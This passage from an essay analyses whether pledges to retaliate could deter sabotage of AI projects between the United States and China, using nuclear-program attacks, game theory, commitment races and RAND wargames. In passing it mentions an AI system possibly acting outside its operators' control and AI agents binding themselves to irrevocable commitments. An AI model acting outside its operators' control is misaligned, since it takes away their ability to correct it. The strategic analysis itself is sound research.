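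Retaliating in kind may also be illegal. Joseph Jarnacki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, said the Ukrainian strikes probably violated international humanitarian law, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers disrupt services in Russia*. Kubo Mačák, a specialist in that law, said a data center is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military operations and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A government that pledged to answer sabotage by bombing the attacker's data centers would have to show that they met both conditions, or rivals might doubt that its lawyers would let it act.

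### Attacks on nuclear programs

Attacks on nuclear programs are meant to stop a rival's project, which makes them closer to what AI strategists fear than Iran's and Ukraine's attacks on data centers. Neither country was trying to stop its enemy from building superintelligence.

| Attack | Threat beforehand | Retaliation | Later attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel bombs Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | No specific threat widely known | None at the time | None until the Gulf War of 1991 |
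| Israel bombs a Syrian reactor, 2007 | None, since the reactor was secret | None | None on a rebuilt reactor, as Syria did not rebuild it |
| Stuxnet damages Iranian centrifuges, about 2009–2010 | No specific threat widely known | Probably cyberattacks on banks and an oil company | Sabotage and killings continued |
| Israel and the United States bomb Iranian nuclear sites, June 2025 | Yes, against both countries | Hundreds of missiles at Israel, 14 at an American base | Paused after 12 days, resumed in 2026 |
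| Israel bombs Iranian nuclear sites, March 2026 | Iran was already retaliating | Hard to separate from the wider war | Ceasefire in April |

Iraq was badly placed to retaliate for Osirak because it was already fighting Iran. It moved its weapons program into secret facilities instead and spent far more on it. The program ended only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and inspectors dismantled what was left. Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's own reactor at Dimona during that war, but this was ten years after Osirak.

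An attacker can make it easier for the victim to do nothing by staying silent, as Israel did after its raid on Syria. Israel did not officially admit to the raid until 2018. Israeli officials thought President Bashar al-Assad would feel less pressure to respond if he wasn't publicly humiliated. Assad's government denied that the bombed building had been a reactor and cleared away the ruins. Public pressure to retaliate could not build up, because neither government wanted the Syrian public to know what had happened. A state that sabotaged a secret AI project could also stay silent to make it easier for its victim not to retaliate.

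The Stuxnet worm destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges (machines that enrich uranium) at Natanz in Iran. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted it. In 2012 hackers wiped tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, and flooded the websites of American banks with traffic. American officials blamed Iran for both. Many analysts saw the attacks as retaliation for Stuxnet, but Iran was also angry about new sanctions on its oil and banks.

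Any retaliation by Iran did not end the sabotage of its nuclear program. Gunmen and bombers killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, and explosions damaged Natanz in 2020 and 2021. After the 2021 explosion, Iran started enriching uranium to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. A country whose AI project had been sabotaged could likewise respond by speeding it up.

The 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear program are the best test of an explicit threat. Days earlier, Iran said it would strike Israel's hidden nuclear sites if Israel attacked, and its defense minister threatened American bases in the region. Israel attacked anyway on 13 June. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel over the next 12 days and killed about 30 people. Israel had probably expected a response like this and judged that it could bear it. It had destroyed much of Iran's air defense the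 year before and crippled Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had armed partly to deter such an attack.

On 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Iran responded by firing 14 missiles at an American base in Qatar, after giving enough warning that nobody died. Iran had retaliated against both attackers as promised, but more mildly against the stronger one, presumably because it feared what the United States would do next. A ceasefire followed on 24 June and lasted about eight months.

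When Israel struck Iranian nuclear facilities again in March 2026, Iran vowed that its retaliation would "no longer be an eye for an eye" (Gambrell and Rising, 2026, *Israel strikes Iran’s nuclear facilities as Tehran vows retaliation*). By then, Iran and its enemies had been exchanging fire for a month.

### Why successful deterrence is hard to see

All of these cases involved an attack, so they exclude those where a threat of retaliation prevented one. They therefore do not show that such threats fail to prevent sabotage in general.

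Suppose rivals consider sabotaging 100 AI projects, and a retaliation pledge covers 50 of them. The rivals attack 10 of the covered projects and 30 of the others. If the projects were otherwise alike, the pledge cut the rate of attack from 60% to 20%. A historian who studies only the 40 attacks will find 10 cases in which the pledge failed and none in which it worked. To calculate the two rates, the historian would also have to know about the 60 plans that the rivals dropped.

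Even with a complete list, the comparison could mislead, because governments tend to make pledges when they already expect an attack. Suppose hardly anyone wanted to sabotage the 50 projects without a pledge, and rivals attacked only 5 of them. The covered projects would then have suffered twice as many attacks, even if the pledge had prevented attacks on 20 of them.

The severity of past retaliation is also misleading. Attackers prefer victims that cannot hit back hard, so those victims are overrepresented among the cases. Iraq was already at war with Iran in 1981, and Syria in 2007 was much weaker than Israel. Their inaction is very weak evidence of how China or the United States would respond to the loss of its leading AI project.

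The cases can still count against sweeping claims. The attacks on Iran in June 2025, for example, show that an attacker can strike even when it expects retaliation.

### Attacks that governments considered and dropped

A partial remedy is to look for plans that governments discussed but did not carry out. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied attacks on nuclear programs that states carried out or seriously considered from 1941 to 2000. They found that a state was more likely to attack or consider attacking another country's program if the two had fought before, if the other country was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policy interests diverged.

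All three factors concern how threatening the program looked to the potential attacker. This fits the earlier inequality, in which the attacker's fear determines how much a threat of retaliation has to achieve. China and the United States have not fought each other directly since the Korean War, but the other two factors would be present if the United States considered whether to let China reach superintelligence first. In the reverse case, autocracy would not count. The comparison is loose, because Fuhrmann and Kreps studied programs in countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. They also counted serious consideration of an attack together with actual attacks, which makes it harder to see what persuaded some governments not to go ahead.

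In 1994 the Clinton administration prepared options for bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. A North Korean negotiator had warned that year that Seoul would become a "sea of fire" in a war, and North Korea had enough artillery near the border to make this believable. American officials expected a war to cause enormous casualties. The United States did not attack. At the height of the crisis, former president Jimmy Carter travelled to Pyongyang and opened the way to a deal that froze the reactor. Fear of retaliation probably made Washington more willing to negotiate, but nobody knows what it would have done if Carter had failed.

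India considered bombing Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta in the early 1980s. By several accounts, the head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission privately told a senior Indian nuclear scientist in 1983 that Pakistan would respond by striking India's nuclear center at Trombay, next to Bombay. India did not attack, though it had other reasons for caution, including the risk of a wider war and the American F-16 fighters that Pakistan had begun to receive.

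Of these cases, Kahuta comes closest to a retaliation pledge that worked. Pakistan threatened to attack India's nuclear program if India carried out the attack it was considering on Pakistan's, and it had aircraft that might reach the target. The warning also implied that Trombay would be safe if Kahuta was. The two governments put that assurance in writing in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January.

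## How retaliation could escalate

India and Pakistan could sign their agreement because their promises were compatible, but the United States and China might make promises that conflict. China could commit to sabotaging any American project that starts an intelligence recursion, and the United States could commit to severe retaliation for any sabotage. If the American project then goes ahead and both governments keep their word, they end up in a fight that neither wanted.

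### When both governments have committed

In the game below, each government decides whether to make its commitment. The numbers are invented, and 0 represents the situation before anyone has committed.

| | United States does not commit | United States commits |
|---|---|---|
| **China does not commit** | 0 each | United States +10, China −10 |
| **China commits** | China +10, United States −10 | −100 each |

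If only China commits, the United States holds its project back, since losing 10 is better than a war. If only the United States commits, China leaves the American project alone for the same reason.

It would be safest if neither government committed, but that outcome is not stable, because a government that expects its rival to hold back can gain 10 by committing. The outcomes in which one government commits and the other gives way are stable, but the game does not determine which one gives way. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each government commits with a probability that leaves the other unable to gain by changing its own.

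If the United States commits with probability p, China expects a payoff of 10(1 − p) − 100p from committing and −10p from not committing. The two are equal when p is 0.1, and the same calculation for the United States gives China a 0.1 chance of committing. Both governments therefore commit in 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1), neither commits in 81%, and exactly one commits in the other 18%. Each side's gains and losses cancel out over that 18%, so its entire expected loss of 1 comes from the cases in which both commit.

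The 1% risk of disaster assumes that each government knows how likely the other is to commit. Suppose each believes that the other has only a 5% chance of committing. Committing then seems to be worth 4.5 (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100), while holding back seems to be worth −0.5. Both commit, and they are certain to collide. A more destructive war makes this mistake worse, even though it makes collisions rarer when both sides judge the odds correctly. If each side lost 1,000 in a collision instead of 100, correct judgment would lead each to commit 1% of the time, and they would collide once in 10,000 times.

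In the table above, a government that knows its rival has committed does better to give way, but some analysts doubt that this is the right game. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by sabotaging its rival whatever the rival does. In equilibrium both countries sabotage each other, even though mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth. The contest becomes less stable when Root adds "wonder weapons" and the possibility of preemptive strikes.

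A retaliation pledge can be seen as an attempt to replace Root's game with a different one. If retaliation is severe enough, sabotage is no longer the best choice against every opponent. But the new game has an outcome far worse than ordinary mutual sabotage, and the two sides may reach it by misjudging each other.

### The rush to commit first

If China can commit first and let the United States see it, the United States has to choose between losing 10 and losing 100. It gives way, and China gains 10. Each government therefore wants to commit first.

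In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) describes this rush among "consequentialists", meaning agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how the situation came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats, however unfair.

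The outcome depends on when each side learns of the other's commitment. If China commits in secret on Monday and the United States commits on Friday without knowing this, China has gained nothing by being first, and the two are heading for conflict. The same happens if American officials hear of China's commitment but think it is a bluff.

The rush also leads to badly designed commitments. Both sides would benefit from learning more about each other first, but each gains by committing while it still knows little. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies severely. Their standards for a fair demand differ slightly, so when they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully and their commitments force them into war. Governments could make a similar mistake over spying. If Chinese hackers copied files from an American developer, Beijing might regard it as ordinary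 espionage, while a hastily written American pledge might define it as sabotage.

Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, and he was writing about AI systems that could make a promise irrevocable by altering their own code. Governments can't bind themselves this way, since a president who has promised to retaliate can still decide not to. Two conflicting pledges might therefore end in an embarrassing retreat. But committing first also gives a government less of an advantage, because its rival may commit as well and wait for it to back down. If neither backs down, they could end up in a conflict, as two drivers crash in a game of chicken when neither swerves.

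### Pledges that depend on the other side's conduct

The two commitments conflict only if the United States starts a recursion. If it pledged to retaliate for sabotage but did not start one, China would not have to carry out its commitment.

The governments could word their pledges so that no event would oblige both of them to act. China would promise to sabotage only projects that started a recursion without international inspection, and the United States would promise to retaliate for sabotage of any other project.

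The United States would give up protection for the project it might most want to protect. Both governments would also have to agree on the facts. If China thought inspectors had missed a hidden data center, it might attack a project the United States considered fully covered.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models when such conditions could hold. Each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, it chooses whether to comply with an agreement to hold back, race openly or cheat in secret. A government that can't see what its own companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that it is complying. The agreement can also fail even when both sides want it, if one doubts that the other will ever allow checks.

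Inspection also deters cheating less as AGI seems to get closer, because less time is left to punish it. Conditional pledges are therefore most useful well before the danger peaks. If a government waits for clear signs of a recursion before negotiating the wording of these pledges, its rival may no longer care about being caught.

A waiting period might prevent some conflicts between pledges. Each government could announce its pledge as a draft that becomes binding after, say, 90 days, and revise it if the other published a conflicting one. This would protect against committing without knowing what the other had pledged, but each side might still wait until the deadline for the other to withdraw. A desperate state might also attack before the pledge took effect.

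### From a cyberattack to a wider war

A conflict could begin with something less dramatic than a missile strike. Suppose China secretly disables some of the chips in an American data center, the United States traces the attack to China, and both governments want to keep their responses proportionate.

The two governments may measure proportion differently. Suppose the United States has five times as many AI chips as China, and China disables 1% of the American chips. The United States responds by disabling the same number of Chinese chips, which is 5% of China's total. Washington considers this an equal response, but Beijing has lost five times as large a share of its chips, so it disables 5% of the American chips. The United States again matches the number, and China loses 25% of its chips. If China then disables 25% of the American chips, the United States would have to disable more chips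 than China has to match the number. In three rounds, a minor intrusion has escalated to the loss of an entire national program, even though each government considers its own responses fair.

The damage from a cyberattack is also hard to control. In 2017 NotPetya, Russian malware aimed at Ukraine, spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, much of it to companies with no part in the conflict. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that cyber operations have rarely had broad, lasting results partly because their effects are hard to predict and experts are scarce. He expects AI agents to ease the shortage of experts more than the other constraints. If he is right, governments may become able to launch much bigger cyberattacks before they get much better at controlling them.

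The United States may also be unable to respond in kind. Gaining hidden access to a particular network can take months, and a government that has promised to act soon may not have access to a Chinese AI developer's systems. It might then use whatever is ready, such as sanctions or missiles. A missile strike can be much more dangerous than a cyberattack that causes the same financial loss, because it can kill people and is visible to the public.

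Retaliation could also escalate because some data centers serve both civilian and military customers. The Pentagon buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now* (Balents, 2026) argues that the industry can no longer describe its buildings as neutral commercial infrastructure. Iran and Russia both justified strikes on data centers by pointing to military uses.

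When military systems and AI projects share a data center, sabotage of the AI project can also look like the start of a war. Suppose China cuts power to a data center to stop a training run, and also disables software that American forces use to track ships near Taiwan. A commander who loses sight of the Chinese fleet may conclude that an invasion is about to begin. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar, has warned of a similar danger with satellites and radars that support both nuclear and conventional forces, because an attack meant to win a conventional battle could look like the start of a nuclear one. Keeping military systems out of the data centers where companies train their most advanced models would reduce this risk, but the armed forces would lose access to some of the best hardware.

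### The commitment trap

A leader may also escalate because of an earlier threat. The political scientist Scott Sagan described this in *The Commitment Trap* (2000), using the example of American hints that a chemical or biological attack might be met with nuclear weapons. He accepted that the hints might deter some attacks, but argued that if one came anyway, the president would feel compelled to carry out the threat to protect the country's reputation for keeping its word, even if conventional weapons would have been enough.

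China believes a retaliation pledge because it expects that an American president would find it painful to do nothing. That pain could also push a president into an unwanted war, so it is hard to make a pledge work without creating this risk.

Presidents have not always carried out the retaliation they seemed to threaten. Before the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein of terrible consequences if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Iraq did not use chemical weapons, but its troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells. Bush did not respond with anything like the nuclear attack his warning had seemed to imply, which he and his advisers had privately ruled out.

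Barack Obama came closer to being trapped by his own threat. In 2012 he called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, he prepared to bomb Syrian government forces. He then asked Congress for approval, which it seemed unlikely to give, and accepted a Russian proposal to remove Syria's declared chemical weapons. He had little wish to attack, but he needed Russia, Syria's ally, to offer a way out.

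These cases fit Snyder and Borghard's finding that leaders rarely suffer much for breaking a threat. A president would find it harder to back out after an attack on American soil. The threats over Kuwaiti oil wells and Syrian civilians concerned harm abroad, so neither president had to explain why he had let an attack on his own country go unpunished after promising to retaliate.

### Attacks made too early or by mistake

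Hidden access to a rival's network can end as soon as the rival repairs the flaw that allowed it. A government that plans to use such access to sabotage an AI project may therefore attack before it is sure the project is dangerous. A rival that is hardening its data centers creates the same pressure to attack early, because a strike that would work this year may fail next year.

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold criticizes MAIM, which requires each country to watch the other closely enough to know when to intervene. He gives four reasons to expect that governments will often misjudge how far a rival has got.

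First, the things that are easiest to count (chips, computing power and data centers) don't measure progress reliably, because better algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from data may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost far less to develop than its American competitors, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

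Second, a breakthrough may come faster than spies can report it. Third, a government has to watch many laboratories, often with several sites each. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models, and he thinks Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate. Fourth, watching is provocative, because an agent who monitors a rival's progress can also steal its methods. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to exaggerate how far behind it is.

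A government can mistake a harmless AI project for a threat or overlook a dangerous one. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud-computing service. The United States sabotages the project, and China retaliates. If the United States instead missed a powerful new model design, China could reach superintelligence without interference.

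Even quite accurate intelligence can produce mostly false alarms if the event it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the United States secretly starts a recursion, and that Chinese intelligence catches 90% of real recursions but raises a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. In 1,000 such years there would be 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about 32% of alarms would be real.

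Whether China attacks on a 32% chance that a recursion is real depends on how much it expects to lose through retaliation. If it would lose 100 by ignoring a real recursion, an attack that removed the whole danger would be worth 32. China would attack if it expected to lose 20 through retaliation, but would wait for better evidence if it expected to lose 40. A believable pledge to retaliate could therefore prevent some mistaken attacks. It would also make the remaining ones more dangerous, because the United States would know it had not started a recursion, consider the attack unprovoked, and respond as promised.

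Arnold worries most that the two fears could reinforce each other. If the United States thinks China is about to attack, it has a reason to strike first, and China knows this. Waiting for more information then becomes dangerous for both. This spiral is more likely when striking first would disable the rival's ability to strike back. But destroying Chinese data centers would leave China's missiles intact, so it would not protect American data centers from retaliation. The spiral is stronger in a purely cyber contest, where the first attacker might disable the systems its rival needs to respond.

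Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they argue that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. Frightened governments would spy on each other and prepare cyberattacks anyway, because their intelligence agencies and cyber commands exist to do this. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might even prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. On this view, MAIM reduces the danger by adding inspections, talks and milder first steps.

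They are right that abandoning MAIM would not make rivals easier to observe, but their reply doesn't fully answer Arnold. A government still has to know when to take the milder steps, and one that has announced a policy of sabotage will probably have plans ready and officials whose job is to recommend using them. Their reply also applies to the retaliation pledge, which does not cause China's mistake about an American project but does affect how much damage follows from it.

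Sarah Kreps starts from the same uncertainty but argues, in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that faster development could improve stability. She thinks the danger comes largely from a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, which faster development could shorten. That would leave fewer years in which to make a mistake. But if the last months are the most frightening, as RAND's model of restraint suggests, faster development could also give governments less time to check what they have been told before they reach that point.

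On 26 September, an intelligence report produced with the help of AI wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying material for a nuclear weapons program, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship before senior officials discovered the error. This account comes from Al Bayan's *خطأ خوارزمي قد يشعل حرباً.. الذكاء الاصطناعي يختبر أمن العلاقات الأمريكية الصينية*, which cites an analysis in *The National Interest*.

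### Evidence from surveys and wargames

Many of these routes begin with a cyberattack, and experiments suggest that people are reluctant to respond to one with force. *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, reports a survey experiment in which Americans were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack on the United States than after a conventional or nuclear attack with comparable effects. Kreps and Schneider conclude that people treat the kind of weapon itself as a threshold. This reluctance makes a cyberattack that spoils a training run less likely to start a war, but it also makes a pledge to retaliate severely for such an attack harder to believe.

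Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer tested a more dangerous situation in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). They had 580 players manage a crisis between two nuclear powers. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could disrupt the enemy's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system was vulnerable. Contrary to the theory of early attack, vulnerable teams did not rush to use their nuclear weapons, though some considered handing launch decisions to subordinates or machines. The greater danger came from teams that had the cyber weapon, because confidence in it encouraged them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. In the AI contest, this is a reason to worry about governments that are sure their sabotage will work, not only those that fear being sabotaged.

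Players in war games seem to act more boldly when they might lose future power than when they face cyber damage alone. In 2025 RAND ran six sessions of a game called Cyber Surprise, described in the newsletter post *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*. RAND analysts, outside experts and some former national security officials played the president's senior advisers. They learned that China had built an AI system that finds and repairs software flaws, and that the United States was losing its access to Chinese networks as a result. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, as well as Taiwan. The evidence suggested that China was responsible, but the AI system might have been acting outside its operators' control, or a third party might have carried out the attacks.

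Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access before it disappeared, and several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". They favoured taking these risks despite having little reliable information about the Chinese system or the progress of comparable American ones.

Other games have had similar results. In Intelligence Rising, which academics have run since 2019, players act as government leaders and company executives. Governments that see themselves falling behind in the game sometimes resort to military action to stop whoever is ahead, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). In a RAND exercise about rival crash programs, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players who thought that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage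 wanted a more aggressive response. This would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures, which is worrying because officials who have time to check are more likely to catch an error, such as the one about the Chinese ship.

Uncertainty about the attacker slows some players more than others. In a cyber game that The Republic of Agora (2025) describes, one security firm blamed the Russian government for a severe attack, another blamed independent activists, and the National Security Agency had not reached a conclusion. Doubts about whether a government was responsible generally made responses slower and more tentative, but some players were ready to accuse Russia and begin retaliating without being certain. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven two-hour games, run by RAND, in which a Chinese propaganda campaign led to physical attacks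 on American AI infrastructure. The players struggled to identify the attacker in time to respond usefully. A pledge to retaliate by a short deadline would have pressed them to act before they knew who was responsible.

RAND has built another game, Breakwater, to study preventive attacks on AI programs. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) says the game explores when the United States or China might use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other's progress, how beliefs about the pace of AI affect willingness to take risks, and what makes the rivalry more or less stable. RAND presents its findings from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, so it is too soon to treat them as estimates of how often a real government would attack.

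All such games are limited because nobody dies if the players choose badly. The designers also decide what the players know and when the crisis begins, and a scenario about a sudden Chinese breakthrough invites drastic action. Everyone in Cyber Surprise played an American official, so no Chinese team could retaliate for the sabotage the players proposed. The games are more useful for learning which arguments persuade people in a crisis than for estimating how likely war is. To learn what effect a retaliation pledge has, researchers could run the same crisis repeatedly with two opposing teams and include the pledge in only half of the games.

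### The US–China channel for AI incidents

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. In a statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November, so the arrangement is too new to have much of a record.

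In November 2024 the leaders of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) suggests that this modest agreement could lead to talks about restraint in developing and using advanced AI.

A channel between governments could be most useful when one of them has not deliberately done anything wrong. If a Chinese company's stray AI agents spoiled an American training run, the Chinese government could warn the American government before American investigators traced the damage, and send the company's records as evidence. An early confession would be hard to mistake for the usual denial, because a saboteur has little reason to reveal an attack that nobody has noticed.

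But the wording of a retaliation pledge affects whether Beijing would make that call. If the United States has promised to punish any damage done by a Chinese company, reporting an accident would expose China to punishment, so Chinese officials may keep quiet and hope that nobody finds out. The United States could encourage them to report accidents by promising a milder response if China discloses them promptly and helps repair the damage.

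The channel also works only if officials on the other side answer. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, American diplomats had trouble reaching Chinese officials for hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials have tended to cut off military contacts to show displeasure, which makes those contacts least reliable when a crisis begins.

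A pledge to retaliate could leave time to talk. For example, the United States might promise to respond to a confirmed cyberattack only after giving the accused government 72 hours to explain. Waiting would do little harm after a cyberattack had ruined a training run, but a president would not wait if missiles were still hitting data centers.

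## Whether giving in invites further threats

A state under threat of sabotage can avoid these dangers by making a concession, which means giving up something of value because of the threat. Many people oppose this even when the demand is small, since they expect a state that gives in once to face more demands. Their argument has four steps:

1. A concession reveals that the victim is weak, or makes it weaker.
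2. Other states notice, including the one that made the threat.
3. They then threaten more often or demand more.
4. Resisting the first demand therefore costs less than giving in to it.

In *Rational Appeasement*, Treisman (2004) finds the view that giving in invites further threats in both Thucydides and Machiavelli. Machiavelli warned that enemies who see you yield "will seek to extort further concessions". The Munich agreement of 1938 made this view conventional wisdom. Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in the hope of peace, but were at war with Germany within a year.

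### The cost of one concession over several rounds

An example with invented numbers shows how much someone making this argument has to prove. A victim loses 5 by conceding to a first demand and 20 by fighting. Three more rounds follow, each with a 20% chance of a new demand if the victim fought and a 60% chance if it conceded.

If later demands also cost 5 and the victim pays them, each later round costs it 3 on average after a concession and 1 after a fight. Over three rounds, that difference adds 6 to the initial 5 for conceding, making 11, which is much less than the 20 for fighting. Fighting would still be worse if a concession made a new demand certain in every round, because the cost of conceding would rise only to 17. Fighting could be the better choice in a longer contest. At the original 60%, conceding would cost 21 if eight rounds followed instead of three.

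If the concession instead weakens the victim, so that the threatener can demand 10 in the next round, 20 in the one after and 40 in the last, the victim expects to lose 0.6 × (10 + 20 + 40) = 42 in the later rounds. After subtracting the 3 it would have expected to lose anyway, its expected loss from conceding is 5 + 42 − 3 = 44, more than twice its loss from fighting.

A demand for 40 works only if the victim would now lose at least 40 by fighting. If it would still lose only 20, it would refuse the last demand, and its loss from conceding would be 32. A threatener that learns only that its victim dislikes fighting can also demand more, but not more than the victim would lose by fighting. In this example, the size of later demands matters more than their number, and the largest demands work only if the victim has become weaker.

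### The chain-store paradox

Economists have studied what a concession reveals with a game about shops. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, imagined a chain store that faces a different potential rival in each of several towns. The rivals decide one after another whether to open a shop, and each sees what happened in the earlier towns. If a rival opens, the store can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. In the version by Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, the payoffs in each town could look like this:

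| Outcome in one town | Rival | Chain store |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | +2 |
| Rival opens, store shares the market | +0.5 | 0 |
| Rival opens, store starts a price war | −0.5 | −1 |

In the last town, the store has no later rivals to scare off, so it will share the market and the rival will open. A price war in the second-to-last town cannot change that, so the store shares there too. The same reasoning works back to the first town, and every rival opens. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that a rival who reasons this way would expect the store to share even if it had fought everyone so far. Yet it seems obvious that the store should fight the first few rivals to deter the rest, and Selten called the result a "disturbing disagreement" between theory and plausible behaviour.

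Kreps and Wilson found that the intuitive answer holds again if rivals think there is a small chance that the store is "strong", meaning that it prefers a price war to sharing the market. A weak store can then fight to look strong.

With three rivals left and a 10% chance that the store is strong, a weak store fights the next rival one time in three. That rival therefore expects a fight with 40% probability (0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓). A strong store always fights, so it accounts for a quarter of those fights, and fighting raises the store's reputation from 10% to 25%. If the store shares the market even once, everyone knows it is weak and all the remaining rivals open.

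This rival stays out only if the chance of a fight is above 50%, so a 40% chance doesn't stop it. But when five or more rivals are left, a weak store has so much to protect that it would certainly fight, so no rival opens. If the chance that the store is strong is only one in a thousand, the same effect requires just over ten remaining rivals.

Milgrom and Roberts reach a similar result by assuming that rivals have a different doubt about the store. The rivals suspect that it may be following a simple rule, such as always fighting, instead of calculating its profits each time. Milgrom and Roberts also find that a reputation is more valuable when the store expects more encounters and cares more about later ones. A government that expects the AI contest to end within a few years has fewer later rounds in which it could benefit from a reputation for resistance.

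These models support the first premise, but they mostly concern a chain store facing many small local shops. Kreps and Wilson also consider a single rival that returns repeatedly and may itself be stubborn, so both players have a reputation to protect. In each round a weak player has only a small chance of giving up, so both may suffer losses for a long time. The United States and China resemble these two rivals more than they resemble the store and the shops. If the United States refuses a demand in order to protect its reputation, China has the same reason not to back down.

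### When fighting leaves a state weaker

Treisman questions the first premise because fighting uses up strength, which the chain-store models leave out. A state that fights the first challenger may show that it is willing to fight but leave itself too weak to fight the second.

In his model, two challengers decide in turn whether to defy a central state. Suppose each challenger owes the state 15 and a fight costs each side 10. A strong state recovers the 15 by fighting, and a weak one recovers nothing. The challengers think there is an 80% chance the state is strong. But after one fight, even a strong state could recover only 7.5 from the second challenger.

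If a strong state fights the first challenger, it gains 15 − 10 = 5. The second challenger then knows that another fight would cost the state 10 to recover 7.5, so it refuses to pay and the state does not fight, which leaves the state with 5 in total.

If the state lets the first challenger keep its 15, the state is still strong enough to fight the second. The second challenger would lose 25 in a fight with a strong state, so it expects to lose 0.8 × 25 = 20 if it refuses to pay. Paying loses it only 15, so it pays, and the state ends up with 15. If fighting didn't weaken the state, it would do better to fight the first challenger, because the second would pay anyway and the state would end up with 20.

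Even a strong state concedes in this case, so conceding does not show weakness. Treisman concludes that observers should ask what was at stake and how damaging a fight would have been. If the United States conceded something to a nuclear-armed North Korea, for example, a country without nuclear weapons would have little reason to expect the same treatment.

His historical example is Britain, which backed down in three disputes with the United States around 1900, over Venezuela's border, the right to build a canal in Central America, and Alaska's border. Britain was worried about France and Russia, and at the height of the Boer War it had 300,000 troops in South Africa. Its retreat over Venezuela in 1896 did not persuade France that it would retreat everywhere. Two years later Britain and France confronted each other at Fashoda in Sudan, the Royal Navy mobilised, and France withdrew.

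Spain put its reputation ahead of its finances in the 1620s and 1630s. The head of its finance council wrote in 1625 that "the lack of money is serious, but it is more important to preserve reputation". Spain's war in Italy helped reduce funding for its forces in the Netherlands from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in the next five years. The Dutch stepped up their attacks and captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628.

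Treisman offers these cases as illustrations, not tests. A critic could read the British one differently, since the United States twice made new demands afterwards. But the political scientist Stephen Rock, whom Treisman cites, looked for evidence that giving way on one matter had led to harsher demands on another and found none.

The argument also depends on having several opponents. Machiavelli limited his warning against yielding to cases "where you have but one enemy", and advised a ruler with more enemies to buy one of them off. If China were the only country threatening American AI projects, the United States would have no other challenger to save its strength for. But a war with China over a data center might leave the United States unable to deter Russia in Europe, in which case a concession to China could protect more than it gave up.

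### Concessions that change the balance of power

A concession can also weaken the victim directly, regardless of what it reveals about the victim. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models two states that divide territory between them. Each year one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes all the territory, and each state's chance of winning depends on how much it held the year before. Both states know all of this, so neither can bluff.

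The results depend on how much a piece of territory adds to military strength. In the example below, each state starts with half the territory and an even chance of winning a war. The damage from a war to the yielding state would equal its benefit from holding the entire territory for a year, and each state values next year 10% less than this one. The figures follow from Fearon's formulas.

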